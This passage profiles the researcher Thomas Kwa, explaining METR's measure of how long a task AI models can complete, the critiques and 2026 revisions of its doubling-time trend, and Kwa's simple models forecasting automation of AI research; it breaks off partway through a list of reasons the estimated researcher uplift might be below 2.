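# Thomas Kwa on measuring AI task time horizons and forecasting automated research

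## Who is Thomas Kwa, and what is a task time horizon?

Thomas Kwa is an AI safety researcher, best known for a 2025 paper that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI models can complete. He shares first authorship with Ben West, and the paper has 25 authors. It was published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models and describes its purpose as informing the public about their risks and capabilities. Kwa worked at METR until late summer 2026. He wrote on 6 September that he had joined OpenAI the week before. His post was about *Research acceleration*, a release of OpenAI's data on how much its models speed up its own research.

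Kwa worked on theory before he turned to measurement. He was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from September 2022 to September 2023, part-time for the last six months. MIRI is a nonprofit that long studied how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its builders intend, and that turned towards policy and public outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. His team first tried to characterise the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new domains while its good behaviour does not, and then moved on to idealised models of goal-directed thinking. In the written dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he said he was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output. The team would take up a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it within days or months. He attributed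 this partly to a shortage of concrete problems, which left the team with hardly any feedback on whether it was making progress, but he said the year taught him to think more concretely about cognition.

He wanted better feedback loops next. METR's staff page, *Thomas Kwa*, lists interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a neural network) through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In the same period he worked with Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso on what goes wrong when a system optimises a flawed measure. He then went to METR, where he worked on the concrete question of how long a task an AI can do.

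### The tasks and the people who timed them

Most AI benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) objected that benchmark tasks are often artificial and often chosen because current models fail them. They also argued that models now reach top scores so quickly that researchers can't use any single benchmark to compare models from 2019 and 2025. They proposed a scale in units of time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon uses an 80% success rate.

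The "time" here is how long a task takes a person, though readers often mistake it for how long the model can work unattended. A one-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its measurements, notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. METR would count debugging a complex system as a long task when each fix exposes the next fault.

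To measure horizons from a couple of seconds up to many hours, Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from one minute to about 30 hours long.
- RE-Bench supplied 7 open-ended problems in machine learning research, each of about eight hours.
- The team wrote 66 new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which it called software atomic actions (SWAA): single steps such as choosing the right file or completing a line of code.

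The short tasks exist because of a gap in the early data. With HCAST and RE-Bench alone the team could measure only models from 2023 onwards, since older ones failed nearly everything, and two years of data gave very wide error bars. Tasks of a few seconds brought GPT-2 and GPT-3 onto the same scale and stretched the record back to 2019. The team wrote them before seeing how any AI model did on them. These examples show the range:

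| Human time | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-chip code to make a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster |

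A program scores every task. This makes scoring inexpensive and consistent, but it excludes work whose quality only a person could judge.

Task lengths come from human baselines, which are timed attempts at a task by skilled people. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and put them in the same computing environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits quantities that differ by ratios. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

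This calculation excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. A task's length is therefore the time it took the people who completed it, which is not quite the same as the time it would take a typical professional. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable successful baseline and estimated the length themselves.

RE-Bench needed a different rule, because its participants were trying to get the best score they could in a fixed time. The team counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it. METR's own staff did the short tasks, using a web tool that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. Kwa wrote in a forum comment that METR had spent well over $100,000 on human baselines, and that what it could measure in future would depend on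 finding realistic tasks that already came with human data.

(The paper's counts wobble slightly. It has 170 tasks in the text and 169 in the breakdown of time estimates, where RE-Bench has six tasks instead of seven, and it gives the number of models as 13 in the introduction and 11 in the summary. None of this matters to the result.)

### From success rates to a horizon

A language model on its own only produces text, so the researchers connected each one to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, shows it the results and keeps the record of its work short enough for it to read. Most models got the same basic scaffold, which was not adjusted for particular tasks, and the models had the same tools as the human participants. The short tasks needed only a simple prompt. Each model attempted each task about eight times. GPT-2 could not read enough text to use the scaffold.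 The researchers gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on them.

Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the threshold for success is roughly human performance. This is strict on the hardest problems, because a model that gets halfway to the human score on a RE-Bench task gets no credit. Tasks that belong to a group of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, each carry less weight so that no one kind of task dominates the results.

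The next step borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. An exam statistician infers how hard a question is from how the candidates fare on it. Kwa and colleagues already had a difficulty rating that owed nothing to the AI models, namely human time, and it turned out to be a good one: the logarithm of a task's length accounts for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. For each model they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. With natural logarithms, the curve is

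p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. Two numbers describe each model. The first, h, is its 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The second, β, is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

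A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 when p is 0.8. The same model would succeed on a four-hour task one time in five. With β = 2, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, which is closer to the 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was close to these numbers, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Across all the models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

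The formula also shows why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. For the model in the example, it would be about 36 seconds. Measuring it would require many tasks of that length and almost no scoring errors, since a single broken task can spoil a 99% success rate.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over tasks that take humans equally long but can differ a lot in difficulty for the model, so the model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

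### The trend as of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, which is equivalent to growth of about 3.3 times a year.

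In 2020, GPT-3 could do some tasks that required writing a few words but failed every task longer than a minute. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from 2023 and 2024, had horizons between 5 and 30 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes. The best model at publication, in March 2025, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour ("around 50 minutes" in the abstract, 59 in the body). The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost exactly the same rate, every 213 days.

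The 95% confidence interval on the doubling time runs from 171 to 249 days. The researchers calculated it by resampling their data 10,000 times, randomly drawing groups of tasks, then tasks, then individual runs, and refitting the line each time. They trusted the slope more than they trusted any single model's measured horizon, because if the task set contains too many easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long together, which raises the line without changing its slope.

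Growth may have sped up in 2024. The doubling time for models from that year alone was 104 days, half the long-run figure, and both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line. But the estimate used only a handful of models over little more than a year, and Kwa and colleagues said the difference was hard to distinguish from noise.

Later in 2025 the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, under the slightly narrower title *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenAI's newer o3, which had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. It still gave a doubling time of seven months and repeated that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

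### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues forecast when an AI will be able to do a month-long task, counting a month as 167 working hours. They chose this threshold partly because a new employee needs about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does.

Going from one hour to a month of work, or 167 working hours, takes about 7.4 doublings, because 2 to the power 7.4 is about 167. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 52 months, so counting from March 2025, the time horizon would reach one month in the middle of 2029.

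The paper's 80% interval runs from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. The simple calculation gives a date slightly before the middle of that range, as expected, because it starts from a model that was already above the trend line. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 makes the date much earlier, with half the probability falling in 2027 and early 2028.

The growth rate matters most in a forecast like this. If METR's horizons were all twice too long, AI would reach a month-long horizon one doubling later, a delay of about seven months. Even a tenfold error would delay it by only about two years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would double, adding 4.8 years in the paper's worked example, which starts from o1.

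The published interval is calculated with a fixed growth rate and covers only noise in past data and choices of method. It leaves out the two things that Kwa and colleagues said made up most of their uncertainty: whether the trend carries over to real work, and whether the growth rate will change. They thought that limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat, and that training models specifically to act over many steps was more likely to speed it up. They also thought AI research would likely be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time left to reach a one-month horizon. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting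 harder to measure.

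## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

In January 2026 Kwa published a note through METR on the limits of time horizons. He still believed the core results, but he thought many readers overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. His list began with the familiar mistake of reading a time horizon as the time an AI can work alone.

He also warned against handing a task to an AI just because the task is shorter than the AI's time horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are expensive or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work gets automated. Even if a better model needs a person to step in half as often, Kwa expected its remaining failures to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

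Kwa used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of how imprecise the estimates are. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Earlier models had error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction. The range was wider for Opus 4.5 because it could do most of the tasks, leaving few that could show its limits. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

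Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, while METR's whole suite had about 170. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

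Kwa stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and by 2030 as the date at which a straight extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon. Both depend on the wide range of task lengths in the data. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so an error that grows with task length has only a small effect on the estimated doubling time. If METR had estimated the shortest tasks correctly but overestimated the longest by a factor of three, the real range would be a little under 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 14% longer.

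The same mistake would matter far more for a claim about recent growth. Going from one hour to 12 hours takes 3.6 doublings, but if the 12-hour tasks really took four hours, there would be only two. Kwa credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with a version of this worry, which is that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human baseline.

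### Does the trend hold outside METR's tasks?

In the first of three checks in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. The average task had about three of these properties, while writing a good research paper might have between nine and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This supports the trend's slope, but only for tasks much less messy than real research.

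The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects. Horizons again grew exponentially, but doubled in under three months. The task lengths came from annotators' estimates instead of timed attempts. If annotators underestimate the easy tasks more than the hard ones, growth will look faster than it was.

For the third, the team used a handful of changes that METR needed in its own code. Contractors who had never seen the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore tells readers to picture a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, though someone who knows the project well might finish it in minutes.

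Kwa then looked beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared METR's tasks with nine other benchmarks, in areas including science questions, maths contests, video understanding, computer use and self-driving. Horizons were fairly similar in maths and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen and click on the right things. Kwa attributed this partly to poor perception. He also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains but very different horizon lengths, so saying that "AI has a five-hour time horizon" means little unless the speaker specifies the kind of work.

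Even within software, the time a task takes humans sometimes doesn't predict how well models do on it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it, even though pay should be a decent proxy for hours of work. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

The most common objection to the chart is that its tasks are unrealistic. Transformer, which regularly cites the chart, published *Against the METR graph*, which objects to people treating it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR accepts much of this criticism. It describes the tasks on its own page as much cleaner than paid work, and its follow-up research found that AI agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged their whole output than when automatic tests scored it. Kwa added that the problem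 is hard to fix because AI companies can train a model on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for themselves.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the gap is still wide. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he projected from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI capability, which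 adds error, but even if they were ten times too long, the corrected horizons would still be three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

Naam also reported that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This criticism is more serious because Kwa's defence depends on the trend's slope rather than its level. But the evidence covers only a few months at one company, while METR's trend covers seven years.

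### Is the growth exponential or faster?

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date. The exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

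Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will become superexponential at some point, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. But he said there was little data on how sharply growth would depart from the exponential trend, and forecasts of automated research depend heavily on that.

The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of each task as well as the ability of each AI. It tries four shapes of growth: exponential, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. With exponential growth, the average predicted date is September 2028 for a one-month horizon and July 2032 for a 125-year horizon. With the simplest accelerating curve,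 the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. The post also tries a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the data have almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the analysis had left out models from before about 2024, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster curve would best fit the full record since 2019. The author added the older models and found that the fits were still very close. The early data also added a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. The critic seems to be right that the record, though good evidence of at least exponential growth so far, is poor evidence about what kind of curve comes next.

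The post also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on what "80% success" means. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on one hour-long task, 80% on a second and 20% on a third. Its success rate is 80% on the task of middling difficulty, but only 65% on one of the three picked at random. Someone deciding whether to use the model cares about the rate on a random task. Calculated that way, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was under a minute, whereas METR had reported about 15 minutes.

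METR's researchers agreed that the random task is the right standard, but said their method already comes close to it because it fits one curve to every attempt at every task of a given length. The critic then withdrew the claim that METR had measured only tasks of typical difficulty, but also doubted that METR's figure matched the random-task standard. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent AI models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only guesses, which add noise that the critic's model treats as real variation in difficulty. Careful analysts have revised the 80% horizon both up and down, so it deserves less trust than the 50% horizon.

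### How good a ruler is human time?

Both disputes stem from the human times. In METR's current suite, 29% of the tasks have no valid baseline, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The share is higher among long tasks; the same statistician recalled that only about five of the 30 longest had been timed. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alex Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

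Noise like this probably makes the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately the ones whose length METR has overestimated. Barry's rough correction cuts these horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Correcting for failed attempts, by contrast, raises horizons. METR drops these attempts, but if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. Kwa defended the choice by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but he accepted that counting failures would make the tasks longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide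 horizons by 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is the best support so far for Kwa's claim that the slope is reliable even where individual horizon estimates aren't. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

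Even with perfect timings, METR's method would still assume that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty for AI changes with human time from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

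This changes how to read the middle of the chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, at the start of the flat stretch, so its successors could lengthen their horizons a lot with a fairly small gain in ability. Later doublings, beyond half an hour, were harder to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, which appears when METR plots the horizons against release dates. Those dates are not used to calculate the horizons. METR has not published a reply, but Barry had already called the time a task takes humans a very imperfect proxy for its difficulty.

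### The trend in 2026

METR has revised its measurements several times since Kwa and colleagues published the paper. In January, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The LessWrong reanalysis applied different statistics to the same suite and got 4.3 months, almost exactly the same as METR's 131 days.

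In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software. A leftover penalty on steep curves had been flattening every model's curve a little, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models and shortened 80% horizons generally. The fix cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then examined how much other defensible choices would matter for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time:

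| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour result is perverse, since extra successes shorten the model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The drop without public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributed the result to how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate.

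All of these figures fall inside the official 95% interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that guess was much too conservative.

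Outside analysts also saw faster progress. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, starting around when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

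That slowdown had not happened by 20 November 2026, when METR published its next major update. Kwa, who had left for OpenAI, is not among its listed contributors. In the update, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, again about ten times a year, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The original seven-month doubling time, counted from one hour in March 2025, would have given a horizon of about seven hours by then. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but a fourfold gap is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

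The seven-month doubling time Kwa defended still fairly summarizes 2019 to early 2025, but the 2030 date he defended for a one-month horizon now looks late. A one-month horizon is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would arrive in the second half of 2027.

The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too, but a 27-hour horizon on tasks that a program can check doesn't measure how long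 a hard-to-score task they could complete.

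## When does Kwa expect AI research to be automated?

In February 2026 Kwa forecast that AI would automate more than 99% of AI research and development (R&D) by late 2032, the median date in his simulations. He described the simulations in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note on METR's website. The forecast doesn't use time horizons, even though he helped invent them.

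He left them out because of what he had seen in the AI Futures Model, a 33-parameter model of AI timelines from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In that model, AI first takes over coding, becoming an "Automated Coder" when it can do all of it. Better "research taste", or judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, then speeds up progress further. The model uses time horizons to estimate how close AI is to the Automated Coder stage, and one parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

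METR's data can't establish the value of that parameter, and Kwa suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine it precisely. He thought even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers would give a narrower range of dates.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's replacement has two equations. The first describes how fast software efficiency S improves, where S is how much AI developers get out of a given amount of computing power:

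dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and extra computing power help. Automation matters because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. When f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. The last term represents ideas getting harder to find: the higher β is, the more research each further improvement takes. (This β has nothing to do with the steepness of METR's success curves.)

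The second equation gives the fraction of tasks automated:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. Automation rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and v sets how steep the curve is. Kwa gives his estimates as 1/v, which is easier to interpret because effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise automation from 50% to 73%. If 1/v is 2.85, effective compute has to grow 17-fold.

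Together the equations form a loop, because better software automates more tasks and this frees people to improve the software faster. These are the inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labor's share of research input, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
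| Combined returns to labor and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, falling from 2-fold to 1.25-fold a year between 2030 and 2058 |

Kwa called the values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around.

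Kwa made three assumptions that he considered conservative. The first is that capabilities don't grow superexponentially unless the inputs do. The second is that AI automates an ever larger fraction of the work but never all of it, whereas in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding passes 100%. The third is that tasks can't substitute for one another, so a research project can't get around a slow human step by doing more of the automated ones. He also let computing power make up for scarce labor somewhat more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which makes the forecast earlier.

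A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Suppose that AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v is 2.85, the midpoints of Kwa's ranges. To reach 99% automation, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. If software improves 5-fold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in about 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031.

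This shortcut leaves out the slowdown in computing power and the diminishing returns to research, both of which would push the date later. It also leaves out the feedback from automation, which would bring it forward. The median date in Kwa's full model is about a year later than the shortcut's (late 2032 in the note's summary, mid-2032 further down). Most of his simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

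Slower automation and faster-rising difficulty delayed the result most. Labor's share of research made little difference, because both labor and computing power grow quickly in the model.

Kwa concluded from trying out variations that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He described a wall as something like growth in computing power and labor slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new for companies to spend their resources on.

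Kwa argued that it would take both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty to get past 2036, but slow automation seems to be enough. In his own sensitivity analysis, the median reaches 2036 once 1/v is above about 3.6, which is inside the range he considered plausible. David Rein, whose view Kwa also recorded, put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2.

Kwa put little weight on the exact date. He spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, and hadn't thought hard about the values he used. The model also can't really be tested against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. It leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy. It also doesn't treat research taste separately, so he didn't use it to predict how fast AI would improve once it was a superhuman researcher.

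Other forecasters considered earlier dates a serious possibility. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

### Two imaginary days with better AI

The model assumes that the work left to people sets the pace. In March 2026 Kwa reported on running a tabletop exercise that gave some idea of what this would be like. Three METR researchers spent two hours playing through two simulated working days. They played themselves, with their real priorities, but with imagined AIs that had a time horizon of about 200 hours. METR expected such AIs in 12 to 18 months. In the game, the rest of the world still had the technology of February 2026, when the best horizon was about 12 hours.

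Most players estimated that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with the AIs of February. The imaginary AIs had a time horizon about 17 times as long. Kwa used the low estimate, a threefold speedup, and since 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3, he suggested that speedup might grow roughly as time horizon to the power 0.39. By that rule, doubling the horizon makes a researcher about 31% faster. A fivefold speedup would give an exponent of 0.57. These figures are based on a few people's impressions of a game, and Kwa warned that optimism about how much they would really get done could have skewed their estimates.

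He thought the bottlenecks were more interesting. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, which left the players to decide what to do next, check the work and understand the results. By the second day, one player, Nate Rush, was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Overnight, an agent could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work, but only on a suitable task, such as optimizing a well-defined metric, so the players had to plan ahead to have one ready.

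Faster coding doesn't shorten other delays. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes about 42 days, with agents working for only about eight hours. Much of the remaining time is spent running experiments, waiting ten days for access to an unreleased model, and giving the company 14 days to review the findings. Tom Cunningham, who also played, thought agents could ease some of these bottlenecks by predicting a reviewer's comments or a survey's results, so that researchers could improve their work before getting the real ones.

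### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

In July Kwa tried to estimate from real data how large the speedup in research could be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the company's staff were each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain.

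The quantity he wanted was researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply one researcher's total effective output. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher three times as fast at everything, including thinking and talking to colleagues. (He calls this serial uplift. Having three times as many researchers would be a parallel uplift of 3, which is worth less because people can't divide up every kind of work.)

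His simplest calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. If researchers used to spend a fraction b of their time coding, code output rises by a factor M, and AI helps with nothing else, then

uplift = M^b

Kwa set b to one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

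This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. If the two are strong complements, like left and right shoes, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. If they are close substitutes, extra code is worth almost as much as anything else a researcher could produce. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth in AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which an "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other:

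| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift estimate hardly depends on whether code and other research work are complements or substitutes, because the eightfold increase in code output is already known. If they are complements, researchers will have moved time from coding to other research, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for code output to rise eightfold. If they are substitutes, researchers will have moved time towards coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by e², or about 7.4 times, which is close to the known increase. The estimate will be less robust to this assumption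 if code output keeps growing.

The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to how researchers used to spend their time. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about b but kept it at one half throughout. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the simple formula would give an uplift of exactly 2.

He also accounted for AI probably speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowered the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. His own central estimate was about 2.5, counting only coding agents. Any help with other work would add to it.

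Kwa saw three plausible ways for the true figure to be below 2:

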